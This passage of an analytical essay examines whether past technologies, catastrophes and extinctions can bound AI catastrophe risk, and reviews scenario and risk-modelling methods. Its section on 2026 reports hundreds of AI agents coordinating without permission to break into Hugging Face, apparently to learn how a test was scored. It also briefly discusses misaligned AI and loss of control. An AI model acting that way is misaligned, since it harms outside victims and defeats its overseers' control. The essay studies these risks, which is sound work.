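In *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance*, a report for the US research organisation RAND, Vermeer (2024) compared AI with nuclear technology, the internet, encryption products and genetic engineering. He chose these four mainly because influential people were already proposing to govern AI in similar ways. For example, Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, had suggested an international body like the International Atomic Energy Agency.

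Vermeer was looking for lessons about governance, but his histories also show what people feared from each technology and what actually happened.

| Technology | What people feared | Worst results in Vermeer's account |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear technology | A war ending in mutual destruction and a nuclear winter | The bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki, and accidents such as Chernobyl |
| The internet | Little at first, later attacks on critical infrastructure | Censorship by authoritarian governments |
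| Encryption products | Loss of the ability to intercept foreign messages | Lost sales for US software firms, and security flaws still turning up in 2023 |
| Genetic engineering | Modified microbes that cause cancer | A Chinese scientist's claim in 2018 to have created the first gene-edited babies |

The nuclear case has by far the worst outcome, but that outcome comes from scenarios of a war that never took place. By a common estimate, the bombs of 1945 killed about 200,000 people, less than 0.01% of the world's population. Writers who compare AI to nuclear weapons because both could end civilisation are therefore relying on a scenario, not a past event. The history is useful as evidence that governments took the scenario seriously, but it can't show how much of humanity a nuclear war would kill, let alone an AI catastrophe.

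### Lessons for governance

Vermeer assumes a level of severity for AI's risks and then picks the history that fits, so his comparisons are not evidence of how dangerous AI is. If AI could cause broad harm, is expensive to build and depends on equipment that governments can monitor, he recommends learning from nuclear governance. If AI poses minimal risks, he recommends the internet as a model. If AI is cheap to develop but dangerous, he prefers the voluntary pauses in genetic engineering to the export controls on encryption, which failed to stop the software from spreading.

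Most of the literature on the nuclear analogy is about governing AI rather than estimating how many people it could kill. Hatz reviewed 43 works that draw on nuclear history and sorted them into four subjects: the early control of a transformative technology, international security, international institutions, and domestic safety rules.

Hatz argues that comparing AI with nuclear technology can be useful even where the two differ. One example is the Baruch Plan, which the United States presented to the United Nations after the Second World War. It would have given an international organisation control of nuclear raw materials and a monopoly on dangerous nuclear work. The Soviet Union rejected it as an attempt to lock in American dominance, and one of the works Hatz reviewed concludes that rivals will not accept an AI agreement that locks in one country's lead. This conclusion is about how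 rival states bargain, so it could be right however many people the worst AI accident would kill.

Several of these works also warn that a single history can show little. Nobody can rerun the 1940s to see whether the bomb could have led to a different outcome. A range built from one past case is a single point and covers no other outcome. Hatz's finding that the analogy is valuable does not conflict with this, because the authors she reviewed did not use it as a range.

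Some organisers deliberately leave out the worst outcomes. *Applying History to Inform Anticipatory AI Governance* (Lempert, Welburn and colleagues, 2025) describes a June 2024 workshop for 12 business leaders, former politicians and technologists. The participants imagined a world in 2045 where AI had made people flourish, then described how society could have got there. They also read three case studies from the nineteenth and early twentieth centuries, on machines that replaced workers, technological booms and busts, and monopolies. The worst outcomes in such cases are poverty, crashes and corporate power. The organisers had said they were setting aside doomsday scenarios, but this isn't clear from the case studies alone.

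### Comparisons that imply a limit

Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *AI as Normal Technology*, come closer to using past technologies to set bounds on what AI could do. They count electricity and the internet as "normal" technologies and expect AI to be another. They accept that AI may transform society, but reject treating it as a separate species that is highly autonomous and possibly superintelligent. They present their view as a description of AI today, a prediction about the foreseeable future and advice on how to treat AI.

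The prediction that AI will spread gradually through the economy, as electricity did, implies a limit on how bad the outcome could be. People should have time to notice harm and correct it, and the worst outcome might resemble the disruption that earlier technologies caused. The essay *AI Is Not Normal Technology* objects that Narayanan and Kapoor move from "impacts arrive gradually" to "this is continuous with past technologies" without justifying the step. The objection is fair because a gradual start can lead to very different outcomes. An epidemic in which cases double every week also begins with a few weeks of small numbers. AI's slow start is therefore weak evidence either way, and the objection doesn't show that AI will depart from the pattern of electricity.

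Narayanan and Kapoor return to the dispute in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* They answer a commentator who agrees that AI's economic effects so far resemble those of an ordinary general-purpose technology, but who thinks its emergent capabilities make its risks fundamentally different. He cites cyberattacks and biological weapons, and wants governments to be able to restrict what companies release. He accepts past technologies as a guide to how AI will spread through the economy but not to how much harm it could do, which is consistent because the same technology can easily be a good analogue for one and a poor analogue for the other. Narayanan and Kapoor reply mainly by describing the drawbacks of such restrictions and proposing ways to make society more resilient, and these proposals could be worthwhile even if the comparison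 with electricity is wrong.

*Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* (2025) uses the Industrial Revolution as the analogue for AI's effects on the economy and nuclear weapons as the analogue for the catastrophic tail. It also concludes that past transitions were disruptive but became governable, citing writing, the printing press, industrialisation and the internet. Four successes out of four still leave a substantial chance of failure. Under Laplace's rule of succession, which starts by treating every possible failure rate as equally likely, the chance that the next case fails after n straight successes is 1/(n + 2). That is one in six after four successes and one in twelve after ten.

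Authors also use past disasters to define what counts as catastrophic. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) calls a risk catastrophic when it affects about 10% of the world's population, and gives the Black Death and the 1918 flu as examples. It puts the flu's toll at 50 to 100 million deaths, about 3–5% of the people then alive, so the flu qualifies only if "affected" includes people who fell ill and recovered. Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, sets the threshold at several million deaths, whereas 10% of today's population is about 800 million people. Readers who agree that AI poses a "catastrophic" risk may therefore have in mind outcomes that differ a hundredfold in scale.

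### Steinhardt's count of catastrophes

In *Base Rates for Catastrophe*, Jacob Steinhardt, an AI researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, combined Wikipedia's lists of wars, famines, epidemics, natural disasters and forced labour. He found 17 events that each killed at least 1% of humanity in less than ten years. Eight were famines, five wars and four epidemics.

Eleven of the 17 have happened since 1500, or about two a century. The probability of an event falls roughly in proportion to its severity (a power law with a tail exponent of 1), so Steinhardt estimates that events killing at least 10% of humanity happen a tenth as often, about once in 500 years. That is a chance of about 5% over the next 25 years.

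The estimate for the larger events relies on the curve, because no event since 1500 has killed 10% of humanity. The worst, the Second World War, killed 3.1%. The curve predicts about one 10% event in that time, with about a 35% chance of none, so the record is consistent with it. But the curve can't be right for events that kill everyone. It implies one about every 5,000 years, and our species has existed for roughly 300,000.

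Steinhardt uses his list of past catastrophes to estimate how often events of each size occur and to find what they have in common. He does not treat the worst event on the list as an upper limit. Global catastrophes either start out large, as climate changes do, or have a way of growing, as when a pathogen copies itself or an army coordinates. He then asks which new technologies share these properties. In another version of the post, *Analyzing the Historical Rate of Catastrophes*, he adds 10 percentage points for AI to the 5% chance of an event that kills 10% of humanity in the next 25 years. Two-thirds of the 15% total is therefore his own judgement about AI, which he had not yet justified in that post.

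### One question, three sets of cases

Suppose a planner wants an upper bound on the share of humanity that an AI catastrophe could kill in its worst decade, and uses the worst outcome from a set of past cases. The set could consist of past technologies, past events of mass death, or the extinctions of other species.

| Set of past cases | Worst case in the set | Upper bound | Deaths among 8 billion people |
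|---|---|---|---|
| Past technologies | None reached 1% | Below 1% | Fewer than 80 million |
| Mass deaths since 1500 | Second World War | 3.1% | 250 million |
| Mass deaths since 230 BC | Black Death | 27.2% | 2.2 billion |
| Extinctions of species | Any species that died out | 100% | 8 billion |

The bound rises more than a hundredfold from the first row to the last, although the question and the method stay the same. The table contains no information about AI. A planner who believes that AI is a technology like any other will use the first row, and one who believes that it resembles a rival species will use the last, so the bound each gets reflects what they already believed.

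The bounds also depend on which events each set includes. Steinhardt finds that no technology has killed 1% of humanity within a decade, but he counts the Second World War as a war, although its armies killed people with bombers and artillery. Attributing those deaths to technology would more than triple the first bound. The second set depends on its starting date. Adding prehistory could raise its bound from 27.2% to 97%, which is Steinhardt's figure for the share of humanity lost around the time of the Toba eruption, an event he leaves out of his table. The figure for the Black Death is also uncertain, since Cirillo and Taleb's data put it at about 35%.

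The third set reaches 100% by definition, because it includes only species whose every member died. SPI-M's three "significant" pandemics were also selected by severity, which made them a poor guide to how common severe pandemics are. Steinhardt explains that human hunters often drove large mammals to extinction over several millennia by keeping birth rates slightly below death rates, so most decades brought only small losses. The set therefore also fits the question badly, since such extinctions show that a species can die out but not that it can happen quickly.

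The same evidence is more informative if it includes the species that survived. About 34% of mammal species died out between 50,000 and 10,000 years ago, compared with about 4% expected at the usual rate. Steinhardt follows a scientific review in attributing most of the excess to humans, with climate change as an important contributor. The losses varied greatly by place and body size.

| Group of large mammals | Share of species lost |
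|---|---|
| Africa south of the Sahara and Arabia | 5% |
| North America | 66% |
| Australia, New Zealand and nearby islands | 67% |
| Worldwide, weighing 50–150 kg | 36% |
| Worldwide, weighing over 1,000 kg | 79% |

African mammals had time to develop defences against humans because they evolved alongside them, while Australian mammals did not. The figures show that a lack of adaptation can matter a great deal, but they can't provide a probability for AI, because a planner would first have to decide which group of animals humanity resembles. Someone who sees AI as a new kind of predator could argue that people resemble the Australian mammals, since humans have never evolved alongside it. An adult human also falls in the 50–150 kg group, but that would be a poor reason to put the risk at 36%.

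Planners can't avoid the choice by calculating the coverage of each set, because that requires a count of the cases, and technologies have no natural count. Events of mass death are easier to count. If there have been 17, and past and future events are exchangeable, the next one has a 1 in 18 chance of being worse than the Black Death. Lempert and colleagues name metallurgy, the steam engine, electricity and the internet as earlier technologies that transformed society. If those four are the set, the next has a 20% chance of being the most harmful so far. If every significant invention counts and there have been a thousand, the chance is 0.1%.

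### The anchoring argument

An argument against bounding AI risk with past cases runs like this:

1. The range of outcomes comes from the cases that somebody chose.
2. Advanced AI differs from all those cases in features that drive severity.
3. The people who use the range treat it as complete.

Therefore the range misleads them about how bad the outcome could be.

The first premise is true of anyone who takes the worst past technology as a limit, and the table above shows how much the choice matters. It is false of Vermeer and of many of the works Hatz reviewed. These authors often chose the nuclear case because they already thought AI could cause harm on a global scale. Their readers can still mistake the analogy for historical evidence of the danger. In Steinhardt's estimate, the premise applies to the 5% but not to the 10 percentage points he added.

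Steinhardt lists the features that the second premise needs. He says AI can copy itself, adapt quickly to new data and learn to coordinate in very large groups, and that it may seek power. He thinks almost no earlier technology could both replicate itself and coordinate. If he is right, past technologies are a poor basis for an upper limit, because they lack the properties that made other catastrophes large. The premise is weaker when applied to his list of mass deaths, since pathogens copy themselves and adapt, and armies coordinate and seek power. AI would be new in combining these features. The premise hardly matters when the past cases are extinctions, because they set the upper limit at 100%, which no outcome can exceed.

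Researchers disagree about how far AI will have these features. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) credits early writers with a conceptual case that sufficiently capable AI could pose risks different in kind from those of earlier technologies. It also notes that there is little empirical precedent and that experts disagree about both the structure of the scenarios and the numbers in them. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) reports that many AI researchers think the loss of human control could lead to extinction, though opinions vary on how likely this is. The second premise therefore rests largely on argument. Narayanan and Kapoor reject it because they don't expect AI to become the autonomous entity it describes.

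Differences from past cases can also make an outcome milder. Steinhardt mentions that AI could help researchers to prevent famine or limit climate change, and could reduce political unrest if it makes people richer. His study of extinctions also suggests caution about the comparison, because a species that wipes out another usually doesn't depend on its victim to reproduce, and predators that do depend on their prey tend to collapse along with it. AI systems currently depend on people to make their chips and run their power stations, so an AI system that killed most of humanity would destroy its own means of survival unless it could first do without human workers. A planner who uses extinctions as the analogue should therefore say when and how that dependence would end.

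The third premise has the least direct evidence. No experiment appears to have tested whether officials who read about electricity or nuclear weapons treat those cases as the limits of what AI could do. Evidence from other subjects suggests that they might. Goodwin's students stayed overconfident after reading two opposite scenarios, and British planners used the SARS figures as if a new disease could not do worse. But people who write about AI and history usually list the differences at length, and Hatz found this throughout the works she reviewed. *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* even asks for guardrails against outcomes beyond the ordinary ones. People who read only the summary would be more likely to treat the range as complete.

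Researchers could test fairly cheaply whether past cases limit what people expect from AI. They could randomly assign officials to read about electricity, epidemics or neither, then ask how likely an AI accident is to kill more than 1% of humanity. If the electricity group gave much lower answers than the group that read about neither, the cases would be limiting what people expect, although the experiment could not show which group was closer to the truth.

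Even if all three premises hold, they show only that an outcome worse than every past case is possible and that users of the range may overlook it. They give no reason to think that such an outcome is likely. The argument is therefore a good reason to stop calling the worst past technology an upper bound, but it gives little support for any particular number in its place.

### Three objections

Critics can reply that every new event looks unique to the people facing it, which is the inside view that Kahneman and Lovallo criticised. Some past fears about technology didn't come true. In the early 1960s President Kennedy warned that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s, but Vermeer counts only ten states that have ever acquired them. In the 1970s biologists feared that modified microbes would spread cancer, but their research later continued without any such disaster.

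These examples are weaker than they look, because people acted on both fears. Governments negotiated a treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons, and the biologists paused the riskiest experiments until they agreed on safety rules. Nobody knows how many countries would have built the bomb without the treaty. The fears may have been exaggerated, the precautions may have worked, or some of both.

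Steinhardt answers the problem of uniqueness better by asking people who think AI is different to name the property that makes it so and show that this property drove past catastrophes. Being new fails this test, since many technologies were new and none killed 1% of humanity. The ability to self-replicate passes, because epidemics have it. The test can also be used to identify weak claims of similarity. For example, the internet and AI are both information technologies, but that tells us little about how many people either could kill.

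A second objection is that no method has been shown to beat base rates, the frequencies of past events in a reference class. Steinhardt writes that most competitive forecasters begin with base rates, and in the study of private-equity investments described earlier, base rates did better than a few familiar analogies. This is a strong reason to start from a base rate when one exists. But these successes come from questions with many similar past cases, where forecasters soon learn whether they were right. They do not show that base rates work for an event worse than any in the class, and a forecaster who uses base rates must still choose the class.

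Steinhardt estimates a 5% chance from past catastrophes, then triples it to 15% because of his view of AI. A critic who gave AI no extra weight would stay at 5%, and one who thought AI as dangerous as a new dominant species might go far above 15%. All three could accept the same historical record and still disagree about how much weight to give the possibility that AI belongs in a different class, which counting past wars and famines can't settle. The base rate is still useful as a common starting point, from which each of them has to state how far they depart and why.

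The third objection is that extreme cases also anchor people, pulling their estimates upward as the higher number did in the wheel-of-fortune experiment. Someone who starts from the extinction of large mammals, or from nuclear war, may overestimate the probability of disaster for the same reason that someone who starts from electricity underestimates it. This is a good reason not to replace a mild analogue with a terrifying one, but it doesn't justify using the mild one, which still biases estimates downward.

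However, overestimating a risk may do more or less harm than underestimating it. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* argues that an unlikely event can be as worrying as a likelier one if it is severe enough. A planner might therefore prefer to overestimate the risk when the precaution is cheap, such as stockpiling a low-priced drug. But an overestimate can do real damage when the measure is expensive or irreversible. In one case from Vermeer's history of encryption, the US government restricted exports of strong encryption to protect national security, and the restrictions left American communications less secure and cost the country's software firms sales abroad.

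### Could the incidents of 2026 become the template?

The cases described so far come from outside AI. In 2026, planners gained cases from AI itself when AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with little supervision) accessed outside computer systems without permission. The best-documented incident involved Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI concluded in its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026) that a group of its own agents had probably attacked the company between 11 and 13 July. Hugging Face had disclosed the attack on 16 July, four days before OpenAI identified its agents as the likely source.

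METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026) that about 1,200 agents that were meant to be isolated had communicated with one another during a test of hacking skills, and that about 700 had joined the attack. Their main aim seems to have been to find out how the test was scored.

This incident deserves planners' attention because it involved current AI systems and a real victim, and because outsiders examined it within weeks. Comparisons with electricity or the Black Death can't offer that combination. The incident also provides some evidence about coordination, one of the features on Steinhardt's list, because hundreds of agents worked together without permission. This was far from coordination on the scale of an army, but it makes the feature harder to dismiss as speculation.

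Planners risk basing the severity of their scenario on the incident as well. In such a scenario, agents would break into a company, someone would notice within days, and the developer would shut them down. British planners made much the same mistake with SARS, and allowing for many more cases did not correct it. A scenario with 500 breached companies instead of one would describe a very bad year for computer security, but it would still not include agents that nobody can shut down, because the original incident had none.

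Known incidents are also likely to make detection look more reliable than it is, since an intrusion that nobody detects never enters the record. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* warns that the duty to report under the European Union's AI law has important limitations, and that incidents like the one at Hugging Face could go unreported unless regulators interpret the law with its purpose in mind. As further examples of this risk, it mentions a May 2026 incident at RubyGems, a software distribution service, and a June breach of an Australian government health portal, both of which came to light later.

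A larger collection would not necessarily correct the problem. According to *The AI Risk Spectrum*, the AI Incident Database holds more than 1,000 cases in which AI systems caused harm or nearly did. With 1,000 cases, the coverage rule would give a chance of less than 0.1% that the next case is the worst so far. But the incidents may not be exchangeable. If AI systems keep becoming more capable, later incidents will tend to involve stronger systems, and the true chance of a new record could be much higher.

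The incidents are unlikely to become everyone's only template, because other cases already have strong supporters. The nuclear analogy is well established among researchers and politicians. Leading AI companies also assess their models for several kinds of danger, including help with biological or chemical weapons, cyberattacks and autonomous behaviour. Chin discusses six catastrophic risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; sudden loss of control; gradual loss of control; environmental damage; and geopolitical conflict. The Hugging Face attack is relevant to cyberattacks and perhaps to sudden loss of control, but it provides almost no information about the other four.

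However, a single agency could easily repeat the SARS error. An official who has to fill in a box for "loss of control of AI" may find the Hugging Face attack as convenient as British officials found SARS, because its dates, victim and number of agents are known.

Chin's approach offers some protection, because it pairs each risk with its own precedent and discusses the similarities and differences. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) similarly distinguishes misaligned AI, harmful use by people, failures within organisations and competition to deploy AI quickly, which may have different causes and need different safeguards. It also separates evidence about existing systems from extrapolation to future ones, and warns that research showing particular ways AI can fail does not establish a probability of extinction. Planners could likewise treat the Hugging Face attack as evidence that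 agents can cooperate without permission and that their developer may be slow to find out. If they also use it to set the size of a scenario, they should state beside the figure that it assumes somebody will again notice the agents in time and be able to stop them.

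## Scenarios that go beyond past cases

Planners can prepare for events worse than any on record by writing several scenarios for the same risk, working out how a real event might have gone worse, asking insurers to price hypothetical events, or modelling the steps that lead to harm. All four methods rely on judgement where there are no past cases to draw on, and they differ mainly in what planners have to judge.

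### Several scenarios for each risk

In January 2021, the UK government commissioned the Royal Academy of Engineering to carry out the first external review of its National Security Risk Assessment, the classified document whose 2019 edition contained the influenza and SARS scenarios. Hallett reports that in September 2021 the Academy advised planners to write a range of scenarios for each risk. It also advised them to set priorities mainly by how much harm a risk could do and how well prepared the country was, rather than by likelihood, because likelihood is hard to estimate.

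Under the old rules, planners included a scenario only if it was likely enough. They could hardly apply that test to a pandemic caused by an unknown disease, because nobody could reliably estimate its probability. Hallett wanted planners to give likelihood less weight but still consider it. If they ignored it entirely, they would have no reason to spend more on pandemics than on equally deadly asteroid impacts.

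In the third of its *Inquiry Recommendations*, the UK Covid-19 Inquiry calls on the UK government and the devolved administrations to stop relying on single reasonable worst-case scenarios. It asks for scenarios that represent both the different risks and the range within each risk, so each risk would need more than one scenario. It also asks planners to consider how to prevent an emergency and how several risks might combine.

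Planners can build such a set from the features of a disease that change what public services have to do. If they consider five routes of transmission, three levels of severity, and whether people spread the disease before they feel ill, they get 30 combinations. They then list what each combination requires and keep only those that need something the others don't. Viruses that kill 2% and 3% of the sick require much the same services, so one scenario can cover both. A virus that spreads before symptoms appear requires far more testing than one that doesn't, so it should have its own scenario even if the death toll is the same.

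This approach also answers much of Katharine Hammond's objection that her unit didn't have the staff for several pandemic scenarios. Thirty full scenarios would certainly have been too many, but the unit could have skipped any that didn't call for a new capability. A short description of how a disease spreads can be enough to reveal a gap, without the detailed figures for admissions and absences that make a full scenario take so much staff time.

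Her objection is stronger for combinations of risks. An assessment with 100 risks has 4,950 pairs, and Hallett accepts that analysing the connections may take a lot of resources. Planners could still begin with the obvious connections, such as the economic effects of the response to a pandemic. In April 2022, a new government board on pandemic diseases noted that the assessments did not fully cover measures such as lockdowns. Lockdown contributed to a 25% fall in GDP between February and April 2020.

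### What the UK government has changed

The 2022 edition of the national assessment introduced more generic scenarios for pandemics and emerging diseases. Hallett welcomed this but thought the improvements were still a work in progress. The Cabinet Office describes the new pandemic scenario in an online version of the National Risk Register, the public edition of the assessment. The scenario covers known and unknown pathogens and an emergency lasting at least nine months. It assumes a respiratory pandemic but not a particular route of transmission.

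The numbers changed much less than the description. The UK Government's pandemic strategy quotes the 2025 register, in which half the population falls ill, 1.34 million people need hospital treatment and 840,000 die. That is 4% of the sick going to hospital and 2.5% dying, the same rates as in the old influenza scenario. The scenario's death toll has risen by 20,000 since 2019 because the population has grown. So planners extended the scenario to all pandemics but kept a fatality ratio that SPI-M had based on influenza alone.

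The UK Government (2025) broadly accepted the Inquiry's recommendations that January and noted that it now updates risks several times a year. In July, the Cabinet Office announced in its *UK Government UK COVID-19 Inquiry Response* (2025) that a review of the assessment's methods would begin late that year, partly to find ways to refer more prominently to additional scenarios and variations. The government planned to start this work more than four years after the Academy recommended a range of scenarios for each risk.

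Two other changes could matter more. The government has set up panels of outside experts to challenge the assumptions behind its assessments, and has begun a pilot with the Academy to assess how well the country could respond to a broader range of scenarios. The panels can correct bad assumptions in scenarios that officials have already written, but the pilot is more likely to reveal missing scenarios because it involves starting from the country's capabilities and looking for events that would overwhelm them.

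Health planners have also moved away from treating influenza as the model for everything. The pandemic strategy names five main routes of transmission: respiratory, oral, blood or sexual, touch, and carriage by living organisms such as mosquitoes. Planning by route can show needs that a single death toll doesn't, since a stockpile of masks does little against a disease that mosquitoes carry. The UK Health Security Agency's *Health Security Risk Assessment* (2025) gives a reasonable worst case for each hazard it includes, with estimates of its likelihood over five years and its effect on health. The hazards fall into seven themes: respiratory infections, four other types of infection, environmental hazards and combined events. This covers more kinds of risk, but one worst case per hazard still doesn't show the range within each.

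The current edition of the register is the UK Government's *National Risk Register 2026* (2026). The first risk highlighted in the government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026) is a pandemic of "disease X", the World Health Organization's name for an unknown pathogen. The name makes it harder for planners to copy one past disease without noticing, but they still need figures for how the disease spreads and how many people it kills.

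Planners can also work from a list of pathogens. In 2025, the New Zealand infectious disease research platform Te Niwha published a report on likely future pandemic agents. Such a list lets planners use what biologists know about viruses that have not yet caused a pandemic. But scientists can list only the agents they know or can imagine. A list from early 2019 could have included coronaviruses as a family, but not the virus that causes Covid-19.

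### Making a past event worse

Planners can also create new scenarios by changing what happened in a real event. Gordon Woo, who models catastrophes for insurers, uses the term "downward counterfactual" for a version of a past event that turns out worse. The method suits risks with few disasters and many near misses, because planners can learn from events they would otherwise ignore for having done little harm.

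To build scenarios that go beyond past cases, analysts start with a real event and list the facts that limited the damage. Then they change one of those facts to something that could plausibly have happened, work out the new loss, and estimate how likely the change was.

SARS is a good candidate. Suppose each patient would infect three others without intervention, and isolating patients once they fall ill prevents 80% of the infections they would cause after that point. If patients infect others only after falling ill, each now infects 0.6 people, and an outbreak of 100 cases causes about 150 more before dying out. Suppose instead that half of the infections happen before patients feel ill. Isolation can't prevent those, so each patient infects 1.8 people, and the tenth round of infections from the same 100 cases contains about 35,700 people. The inputs are illustrative, but planners could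 have done this calculation years before Covid-19 and seen how much their figure of 200 deaths depended on when patients became infectious.

Near misses can also improve an estimate of frequency. Suppose a country has had ten dangerous incidents in 50 years, each with a one in ten chance of becoming a disaster. On average, one of the ten would become a disaster, but there is a 35% chance that none would. If none did, counting only disasters would give a rate of zero, while counting the incidents would still give an estimate of one disaster every 50 years. That estimate is only as good as the judgement that each incident had a one in ten chance.

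Planners who consider only worse versions of past events alongside what happened will overestimate the average outcome, because those events could also have turned out better. If an accident that killed 100 people could equally well have killed 10 or 1,000, the average over all three versions is 370. Leaving out the milder version raises it to 550. Downward counterfactuals are therefore more useful for finding an upper limit than for estimating a typical loss.

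The upper limit depends on how many facts about a past event planners change. If each change has a one in ten chance and the changes are independent, a scenario with four changes has a probability of 1 in 10,000. Planners who don't keep track of these probabilities can construct a catastrophic version of almost any incident.

The new scenarios also tend to resemble the old event. An analyst starting from the 2026 attack on Hugging Face could easily imagine that nobody noticed the AI agents for months, or that OpenAI could not shut them down. Both would be useful additions, but the analyst would be less likely to think of a catastrophe that didn't involve hacking.

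### Pricing events that nobody has seen

Insurers sometimes have to price events that have never happened. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) describes an exercise under the US Terrorism Risk Insurance Act, which created the federal terrorism insurance programme. The programme gave insurers a scenario in which a car bomb spreads radioactive caesium over part of Atlanta, and it specified the street corner, the time and the wind. Insurers had to estimate their losses from damaged property, interrupted business and injured workers.

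The detail lets an insurer answer the question by looking up which of its customers are inside the contaminated area. But the questions were mainly about losses. The probability of a bomb at that corner at 11:00 on a particular Tuesday is almost zero, and a planner needs the probability of the whole class of similar attacks. The exercise is therefore a precedent for estimating the severity of an imagined event, but not its frequency.

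Carpenter and colleagues want to use both estimates for AI. They think analysts underestimate AI risks because they look only at past harm, and they sort possible catastrophes into events nobody has imagined, events people have imagined but not observed, and events that have happened. An agency would write a detailed story about an AI catastrophe, which would move that event from the first category to the second. A separate group of underwriters would estimate the catastrophe's probability and cost. The agency would combine their estimates with data on real events, publish the result and start again with a new story.

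The estimate adds two products:

expected loss per year = (frequency × average loss of observed events) + (frequency × average loss of imagined events).

The figures below are invented to show how this works.

| | Frequency | Average loss | Loss per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observed events | Once in 10 years | $1 billion | $100 million |
| Imagined events | Once in 100 years | $50 billion | $500 million |

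An analyst who uses only observed losses estimates $100 million a year, a sixth of the combined estimate of $600 million. Carpenter and colleagues allow for analysts who include some of the imagined risk without a formal exercise. If an analyst includes a fifth of it, the estimate rises to $200 million, still $400 million too low. The analyst also underestimates how much losses could vary, because the largest ones are missing.

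Carpenter and colleagues call this shortfall a bias, but they measure it against their own estimate rather than the true total. Ignoring the underwriters' figures leads to an underestimate if those figures are right. But if the imagined events happen only once in 1,000 years, the true total is $150 million. An estimate from observed losses alone is then $50 million too low, and one that uses the underwriters' figures is $450 million too high.

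In this example, adding the underwriters' figure improves the estimate as long as that figure is less than twice the true one. But a frequency estimate for an unprecedented event could easily be ten times too high, so planners can't assume that including imagined events will make the total more accurate.

The mathematics doesn't settle this because Carpenter and colleagues assume that underwriters' errors in estimating losses average out to zero. Such errors make the result less precise but don't bias it. If underwriters tend to overestimate losses from frightening events, adding more scenarios will not cancel out the error.

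A single overanxious estimate affects the average less as the number of scenarios for the same risk grows. If four scenarios each imply a loss of $500 million a year and a fifth implies $10 billion, the average is $2.4 billion. With 99 scenarios at $500 million instead of four, the average is $595 million. However, averaging would dilute a correct warning in the same way.

Their stronger protection is to keep the underwriters separate from the writers. An underwriter who has not spent weeks on a story has less reason to defend it and can give it a very low probability. In the model, the separation improves the estimate if underwriters become sufficiently sceptical as the imagined disaster gets larger, but Carpenter and colleagues did not test whether they do.

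The model also assumes that catastrophes are independent of one another, although a newly discovered software weakness could lead to a series of attacks. And it requires a finite average loss. If losses are uncapped and have a tail as heavy as the one Cirillo and Taleb first fitted to epidemics, the average that the model estimates doesn't exist.

Carpenter and colleagues acknowledge that catastrophes may come in clusters and that people may mostly invent events like those they already know. They also point out that, unlike a flood, a misaligned AI system (one with goals its developers did not intend) might read the published stories and choose an action nobody had imagined. Keeping some stories secret would reduce this danger but make them harder for outsiders to check.

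Nobody knows how much risk comes from scenarios that no one has imagined, and an agency with a long catalogue of scenarios may wrongly conclude that little is left. Planners can get some idea by checking each new incident against the catalogue. If three of the next ten serious incidents resemble nothing in it, the catalogue is still missing a large share of incidents, at least those of that size.

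### Modelling the steps to harm

Causal models divide an unprecedented event into smaller steps, some of which planners can observe. In *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) propose doing this for AI by combining scenario building with risk estimation. Analysts first describe how a hazard could lead to harm, then estimate the likelihood and severity of each step.

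Touzet and colleagues argue that risk assessment needs both scenarios and estimates. Estimates made without scenarios cover whatever is easy to measure and can miss important paths to harm, and a regulator can't use scenarios alone to decide whether a precaution is worth its cost. They point out that most published estimates of AI risk only measure what a model can do. To estimate the risk from a model that scores highly on a test of biological knowledge, analysts also need to know who would misuse it, what else those people would need and how many people they could harm.

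Suppose a catastrophe requires four steps: somebody attempts an attack, an AI system gives useful help, the attacker carries out the plan, and the defences fail. If each step has a 10% chance and the steps are independent, the chance of all four happening is 1 in 10,000. But the steps may well be related, since an attacker skilled enough to get useful help is also more likely to succeed with the rest. If the first step still has a 10% chance but each later step has a 50% chance once the previous one has happened, the chance of all four rises to 1 in 80, which is 125 times as high. Touzet and colleagues criticise published estimates for giving too little attention to such dependencies.

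Errors in the steps also multiply. If each of the four estimates could be three times too high or too low, the result could be wrong by a factor of 81 in either direction. If the errors are independent, they partly cancel out, and a factor of nine is more typical. Such a rough estimate may still be good enough to compare two precautions. A measure that halves the chance of one step halves the risk from that path whatever the other probabilities are, as long as it doesn't change them.

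Planners can also update one step without redoing the others. Carpenter and colleagues describe a 2024 RAND exercise in which researchers played attackers planning a biological attack, and access to a language model made little difference to their plans. That result could inform the estimate for the second step for the language models of the time. Planners would have to replace that estimate as language models improved, but they could keep others, such as how quickly hospitals detect an outbreak.

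Engineers already use such methods in nuclear power and aviation. All five industries that Touzet and colleagues studied combine estimated probabilities with firm guarantees against the worst events. Engineers can sometimes prove that a component will stay within a limit because people designed every part of it. Developers train AI models on data instead of specifying their inner workings by hand, which makes similar guarantees much harder to give. Touzet and colleagues therefore call for research into AI systems that can be proven safe. Until such systems exist, planners have to rely more on estimated probabilities, even though they have little data to base them on.

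A causal model also leaves out any path its builders didn't think of. Most published AI scenarios cover a single area, such as cyberattacks or biological weapons, and usually only part of the path from hazard to harm. If analysts model two paths and miss a third, their estimate of the total risk will be too low even if their probabilities for the first two are accurate.

### Scenarios for AI to 2030

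Some scenario sets are broader and describe how AI itself might develop. The OECD and the International AI Safety Report, an expert review backed by many governments, both set out possible courses for AI up to 2030, from a stall in progress to a sharp acceleration. Planners who consider several courses, rather than only the one that seems most likely that year, can look for measures that would be useful in all of them, such as better incident reporting.

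These scenarios vary how fast AI systems improve. They don't bound the harm from AI, because even a slow scenario can include a catastrophe if people use a moderately capable system badly. Planners could combine the scenarios with a causal model by estimating each step separately for each one. If faster progress raises the chance that an AI system gives an attacker useful help from 10% to 50%, and nothing else changes, the risk from that path becomes five times as high. But if defenders also get better tools, the risk may rise less or even fall, so planners can't assume that the fastest scenario is the most dangerous.

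### Vivid stories and untested judgement

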